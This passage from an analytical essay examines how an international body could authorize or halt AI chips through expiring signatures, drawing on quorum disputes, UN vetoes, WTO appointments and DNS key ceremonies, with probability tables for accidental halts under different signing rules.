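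The default changes if the commission recommends rejection or makes no recommendation. The council may still approve the plan, but only under its ordinary rule for important questions, which requires support from two thirds of those voting and no majority against in any chamber. If 20 members support a plan and 16 oppose it, the plan passes if the commission recommends approval and fails otherwise. The council formally makes the decision, but the commission's experts determine which side needs to win the required majority.

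A body that licensed individual data centers could use the same arrangement. If safety inspectors approved a center, its chips would keep running unless a supermajority of the body objected. If the inspectors did not approve it, the operator would need a supermajority in favor to keep the chips running. This would protect operators from political votes, but it would also make the inspectors' appointments far more contentious, since anyone who controlled the inspectors would control the default.

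The seabed rule has worked smoothly for exploration, with about thirty contracts by 2025. The authority had not approved any plan for commercial mining by then, partly because its members had not finished the rules for it. In June 2021 Nauru, which sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, invoked a clause that gave the council two years to finish them. After that, the council would have to consider applications even if the rules were unfinished. It missed the deadline in July 2023, and governments then disagreed about how far the clause obliged them to approve a plan.

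In April 2025 The Metals Company applied instead to the United States for permission to mine in international waters, under an American law from 1980. The United States has never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which set up the International Seabed Authority. Other governments and the authority's secretary-general objected that no country could license such mining alone. The authority's default rule favored applicants, but the company still bypassed it because it expected the United States to act faster.

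### Which of these failures a chip lock could prevent

A fixed expiry date is less open to dispute than a clause that someone has to activate. Nobody disputed that the permission for aid to Syria had an end date of 10 July 2023, but governments disputed the return of sanctions on Iran in both 2020 and 2025 because it depended on whether a complaint was valid. A fixed date also suits the hardware better, because a chip can compare a date with its clock but cannot check whether a government has followed the right procedure.

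The lock would also make some legal disputes less important. Russia and China could ignore the snapback because sanctions work only if governments apply them, whereas locked chips would stop running regardless of what any government thought of the vote. But if enough members believed that a failed renewal was legally void, they could sign anyway, and the chips would accept their signatures even if the charter forbade them to sign.

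A lock would do little to stop members from holding up a renewal to win concessions, which theory predicts they will do. Russia reduced the Syrian crossings from four to one partly because a complete lapse would hurt it much less than it would hurt the governments paying for the aid. Hungary had more to lose from a break with its partners and gained less. By this reasoning, the risk comes mainly from members that have little AI computing of their own, or plenty outside the lock. A country whose banks and hospitals run on locked chips could also threaten a halt, but other members would have more reason to doubt the threat.

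Escaping a voting rule by switching to another legal basis is harder to judge, because it was sometimes the only thing that limited the damage. The convoys to Syria resumed on the basis of the government's consent, and the EU kept €210 billion frozen by moving the freeze to an article with no veto. People who wanted the aid and the freeze would probably see both as reasonable fixes. But during a halt, a similar switch could restart the chips while the danger remained, perhaps through an emergency clause meant for something else. Founders who want a halt to last would have to rule out such switches in advance, but that would also leave members without a quick remedy if the chips stopped because of a dispute like the one over nine months or six.

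## The record of missing members and missing signatures

A body can also fail to decide because too few members take part. Some stay away on purpose, while others miss a flight, lose a signing key or never get appointed. In a default-lapse body, where the chips stop unless enough members sign, a missing signature has the same effect as a refusal, whatever the reason for it.

### When staying away beats voting no

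A quorum rule prevents a few members from deciding for those who are absent. In 2006 fewer than 500 of the International Astronomical Union's roughly 10,000 members voted on the resolution that made Pluto a dwarf planet, because most attendees had already left the meeting. The union had no quorum rule to prevent this.

But a quorum also gives opponents a second way to win. Suppose s members support a motion, m oppose it, nobody abstains, and a valid vote needs q members in the room. If the decision takes a majority of those present and voting, the opponents lose the vote when s is greater than m. If they leave the room, only the s supporters remain, and they cannot hold a vote when s is less than q. Leaving therefore beats voting no whenever

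m < s < q.

In a body of fifteen with a quorum of eight, a minority cannot block a motion by walking out when all the other members attend. Breaking the quorum would take eight opponents, who could defeat the motion by voting. Suppose three members are absent for other reasons, leaving seven supporters and five opponents. The motion passes seven to five if the opponents vote, but fails for lack of a quorum if they leave. A higher quorum, like the ten of fifteen in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty, lets a minority block a motion this way even when no one else is absent.

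If a motion needs a majority of all members, opponents gain nothing by leaving, because an absence has the same effect as a no vote. The UN Security Council has no quorum rule and instead requires a fixed number of yes votes, just as a chip that counts signatures requires a fixed number of signatures.

Punishing absence is another possible remedy, though an unreliable one. Oregon's legislature needs two thirds of its members for a quorum, and Republican minorities have repeatedly walked out to block bills. In 2022 voters barred legislators with ten unexcused absences from serving another term. Ten senators still reached that number the next year, in a six-week walkout. An authorizing body could suspend the vote of a government that kept missing meetings. But if the chips still required ten signatures, the suspension would only make renewal harder, because fewer governments could sign.

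### The whale sanctuary

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) has twice had trouble with missing members, both times over a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic. Creating the sanctuary requires three quarters of the votes, and the IWC's rules define a quorum as "attendance by a majority of the members". In 2011, according to BBC's *Whaling*, fourteen Latin American countries demanded a decision on the last day of the meeting, by vote if necessary. Twenty-one opponents left the room, and the vote did not take place.

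In October 2022 the IWC scheduled a vote on the sanctuary for after lunch, and sixteen governments did not come back. (OceanCare's *IWC keeps moratorium in place* (2022) counts seventeen.) That left 42 of the 88 members in the room, three short of a majority. Supporters argued that "attendance" meant attending the meeting as a whole, and delegates had registered by scanning their badges at the door of the hall, according to Mark Simmonds, OceanCare's director of science. The prevailing view was that only members in the room counted, and the chair closed the item without a vote.

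The sixteen absent governments might have defeated the sanctuary if they had stayed and voted no. According to Robin des Bois' *Whales in the red n°3*, 52 of the governments present the day before had the right to vote, so fourteen no votes would have been enough. But if three or more of the sixteen had no vote, and everyone else voted yes, the sanctuary would have passed. Humane Society International reported that enough countries had intended to vote in favor. Leaving was safer because it worked whether or not each absent government had a vote.

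The IWC made the quorum rule the first item for its next meeting, in Lima in 2024. Members could have changed the rule by simple majority. They considered three changes but could not reach consensus on any, so the old wording stayed (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024*, 2024).

The acting chair, Nick Gales, solved the immediate problem by interpreting the existing rule. He would count members at the start of each 90-minute session, and a quorum then would stand until the session ended. He also promised to announce in advance the sessions in which members would make decisions, according to IWC's *CO2412 Recommendaiton 2024 by Consensus* (2024). Opponents could no longer break a quorum by walking out mid-session, but they could still stay away from the start, and they would know from the announcement which sessions to skip.

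This time the opponents stayed and defeated the sanctuary proposal, with 40 votes for, 14 against and three abstentions, according to IFAW's *Whale Sanctuary harpooned, Japan rebuked at Whaling Commission meeting* (2024). The proposal received 74.1% of the votes cast and would have passed if one opponent had abstained. Gales's ruling may have mattered less than attendance, because 68 governments had come to Lima and the 14 opponents could not have broken the quorum alone.

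The IWC asked for two options on the quorum rule at its next meeting, which took place in Hobart in September and October 2026. Alberts (2026) reported in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* that all 89 members sent delegates. El Chubut's *La Comisión Ballenera Internacional fracasó en su nuevo intento* (2026) reports that the sanctuary proposal again fell short of the three-quarters majority it needed, and mentions no new quorum rule. With all 89 members present, 45 would have to leave to break the quorum, and that many could easily defeat the sanctuary by voting against it. Helping poorer members pay for travel and get visas may therefore do as much to prevent walkouts as improving the wording of the quorum rule.

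### A court with too few judges

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body lost its quorum because vacant seats went unfilled, although no sitting judge stayed away. It had seven seats, and three judges had to hear each appeal. Filling a seat required a consensus of the WTO's member governments. The United States complained that the judges were exceeding their powers and missing their deadlines, and from 2017 it blocked every new appointment. The judges' terms kept expiring, and after two ended on 10 December 2019, only one judge remained and the Appellate Body could no longer take new appeals.

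By early 2025 about 130 governments had asked more than eighty times to start filling the seats, and the United States had refused each time.

To prevent vetoes of the rulings themselves, the WTO had made each ruling take effect unless every member government, including the winner, agreed to reject it. But a government that lost in the lower panel could now block the ruling by appealing to a court that could not hear cases. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after the European Union won a case against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore. The EU, China and others set up a substitute appeal procedure in 2020, but it covers only the governments that join it.

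An authorizing body could lose its signers in the same way. If renewal requires ten of fifteen signatures and replacing a signer requires consensus, one government can block replacements until six seats are empty and the chips stop. The founders could let each signer stay in office until a successor takes office. A government that liked the existing signers might then block their successors, but the chips would keep running and members could still vote to halt them.

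### The empty Soviet chair

In 1950 the Soviet Union missed its chance to veto UN action in Korea because it was boycotting the Security Council. Its delegate had stayed away since January because the Nationalist government in Taiwan still held China's seat. North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June. Two days later the Council recommended that UN members help defend the South, with seven votes in favor, the minimum required from its eleven members.

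The Soviet government called the decision illegal because the UN Charter required "the concurring votes of the permanent members", which was a reasonable reading of the text. But the Security Council had already stopped counting a permanent member's abstention as a veto, and the other members treated an absence the same way. The Soviet delegate returned on 1 August and began using the veto again.

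The Security Council could read "concurring votes" as "no objection" when it needed to, but members could not reinterpret the requirement in a chip that needs a missing member's signature to run. Under Buterin's three-of-three rule, a boycott like the Soviet one would have stopped every covered chip within a week, even over an unrelated dispute about a seat.

### Signing the internet's root

The internet's Domain Name System, which turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses, has one of the longest records of people regularly meeting to sign something that expires. The root zone, at the top of the system, lists the servers responsible for .com, .org and every other top-level domain. Since 2010 the list has carried digital signatures so that computers can detect a forged copy. If the signatures expired, computers that check them would reject the list, and their users would soon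 be unable to reach most websites.

The nonprofit ICANN keeps the main signing key inside tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in Virginia and California. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community, and three of the seven must take part to operate a device. Their smartcards are in deposit boxes in a safe, and each volunteer keeps a key to one box. A separate group of seven safeguards the means of recovering a backup, and five of them must take part to recover it.

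The volunteers normally meet four times a year for a filmed ceremony, where they sign the shorter-lived keys that the company Verisign uses to sign the list every day. Each ceremony produces signatures for a full quarter. Each signature lasts about three weeks and overlaps with the next, and Verisign puts them into use in turn.

The system had two difficult ceremonies in 2020. The first was planned for 12 February, but the day before, staff in California found that they could not open one of the safes. A locksmith drilled through the lock, and the ceremony took place on 16 February, four days late. The signatures were for the quarter starting on 1 April, so ICANN had more than six weeks to spare.

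When the pandemic made travel impossible, ICANN moved the April ceremony from Virginia to California, where a few staff members could still get into the building. Volunteers mailed their deposit-box keys to the staff and followed the proceedings by video. To avoid repeating this a few months later, the participants produced nine months of signatures instead of three and held the next ceremony in February 2021.

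Volunteers hold the box keys so that ICANN staff cannot use the signing key alone, and ICANN relaxed that safeguard to keep the system running. This was sensible for a list that should never go offline, but a body that authorizes chips to run must also be able to stop them. If such a body had given chip owners nine months of authorizations in April 2020, it could not have halted their chips until the following year.

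### Committees that can pause but not restart

Some blockchain financial services let a small committee stop them but not restart them. On Compound, a lending service, a committee called the pause guardian can suspend new loans and certain other operations. Restarting them requires a vote of the service's token holders, with at least 400,000 votes in favor, a process that takes about a week. The rules differ because a thief can empty a service in minutes, while most customers can wait a week.

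The committee could not stop the payments in September 2021, when a faulty update let some users claim about $80 million in tokens that Compound did not owe them, because the pause switch did not cover those claims. Compound could repair the fault only through the week-long vote, and before the repair took effect, someone triggered a transfer that exposed tens of millions of dollars more. If the founders of an authorizing body set a low threshold for halting, they would likewise need to check that the halt covers whatever might go wrong, including a faulty update to the chips' security processors.

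Balancer, a trading service, let its committee pause many of its older pools of customers' money only for a limited time after each pool was created. The limit reassured customers that nobody could freeze their money forever. In November 2025 a thief exploited a rounding error and took more than $100 million. Balancer paused the pools it still could, but the deadline had passed for many others.

Both cases concern theft, which people can usually recognize within hours. They are weaker evidence about halting AI, because members might argue for months over whether anything had gone wrong.

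### The risk of stopping by accident

In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of cryptography researchers, could not open the results of its own election because doing so required all three trustees and one had lost his part of the key. The association held the election again and decided to require only two of the three trustees in future.

Weekly renewal gives members many more chances to fail. Suppose that each of Buterin's three bodies wants the chips to run but fails to sign in 1% of weeks, independently of the others. Each would miss about one week every two years, which would be a good record for an international organization. All three would sign in a given week with probability 0.99³, or 97.03%, and in all 52 weeks of a year with probability 0.99¹⁵⁶, or 20.8%. So there is a 79% chance that the chips would stop by accident at least once in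 a year.

If two of the three signatures are enough, the chips stop only when at least two bodies fail to sign in the same week. The probability is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or 0.0298% a week, which is about 1.5% a year. An accidental halt would happen about every 65 years on average, compared with about every eight months if all three signatures were required.

The second figure depends heavily on the bodies failing independently. If a shared cause, such as a fault in software that all three use, also stopped them all from signing in one week out of a thousand, the annual risk under a two-of-three rule would rise from 1.5% to 6.5%. Using different software, suppliers and communication lines would reduce this risk, but adding a fourth body with the same equipment would not.

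In a larger body, the risk of accident depends on how many members support renewal. The table assumes that the body has fifteen members, that renewal takes ten signatures, and that each supporter independently misses 1% of weeks.

| Members who refuse to sign | Supporters | Supporters who can be missing | Chance of an accidental lapse in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 5 | Less than 0.0001% |
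| 3 | 12 | 2 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 11 | 1 | 24% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 99.5% |

A body that has renewed without trouble for years could become very unreliable after one or two governments change sides, even though a large enough majority still wants the chips to run.

### Preventing accidents without slowing the halt

The easiest remedy is probably to give each body substitute signers. If two officials hold separate keys, either can sign for their body, and each is independently unavailable in 1% of weeks, then the body misses only one week in 10,000. Under a three-of-three rule, this cuts the annual risk of having too few signatures from 79% to 1.5%, the same as under two of three without substitutes. Any one body can still halt the chips, and just as quickly. But a thief has twice as many keys to target, and a body that wants a halt must make sure both its officials refuse to sign.

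A grace period lets the chips run for a while after their authorization expires. With one week of grace, they stop only if two weekly renewals in a row fail, which reduces the annual risk under a three-of-three rule to 4.3%. It also delays every deliberate halt by up to a week, because the chips keep running whatever the reason for a missing signature. The 4.3% figure depends on a signer who misses one week being likely to return the next, which is true of someone who was ill but not of someone who lost a key. A day or two of grace might be enough to cover missed deadlines, and the chips could run at reduced speed during that time.

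Issuing authorizations in advance has the same effect on the chip as a longer grace period. If members meet each week to sign authorizations covering the next four weeks and give them to the chips' owners, four renewals in a row must fail before the chips stop. A halt then takes up to four weeks. Members could avoid the delay by leaving the later authorizations with a custodian, but the custodian would have the dangerous powers already described.

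The remaining option is to treat "no answer" differently from "no". A body that wanted a halt would send a signed refusal, and a secretariat would sign on behalf of any body that stayed silent, if at least one other body had signed. If voting opened a few days before the old authorization expired, waiting for answers would not delay a halt. But someone who cut off a body's communications could cause its refusal to be counted as consent. The secretariat could also ignore a refusal and claim it never arrived. A default-lapse design is meant to stop the chips if the people in charge can no longer act, and this option gives up much of that protection.

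The table compares the remedies for three bodies that vote weekly. Except where it shows two of three, all three bodies must normally sign.

| Arrangement | Chance of an accidental halt in a year | Longest wait before a halt takes effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 79% | 1 week | Frequent accidents |
| Two of three | 1.5% | 1 week | One alarmed body cannot halt the chips |
| Two officials for each body | 1.5% | 1 week | More keys to steal |
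| One week of grace | 4.3% | 2 weeks | A slower halt |
| Four weeks of authorizations, renewed weekly | Less than 0.01% | 4 weeks | A much slower halt |
| Silence counts as consent | Less than 0.01% | 1 week | Blocked messages can prevent a halt |

Some founders may think even a week is too long to wait for a halt. Daily authorizations would shorten the wait to a day, but would also give each body 365 chances a year to miss a signature. If each official is unavailable on 1% of days, three bodies with one official each are almost certain to stop the chips by accident within a year. With two officials for each body, the risk is about 10%, and with three it is about 0.1%. A fast halt therefore needs people on duty every day, including weekends and holidays, with the authority to sign without waiting for their governments to meet.
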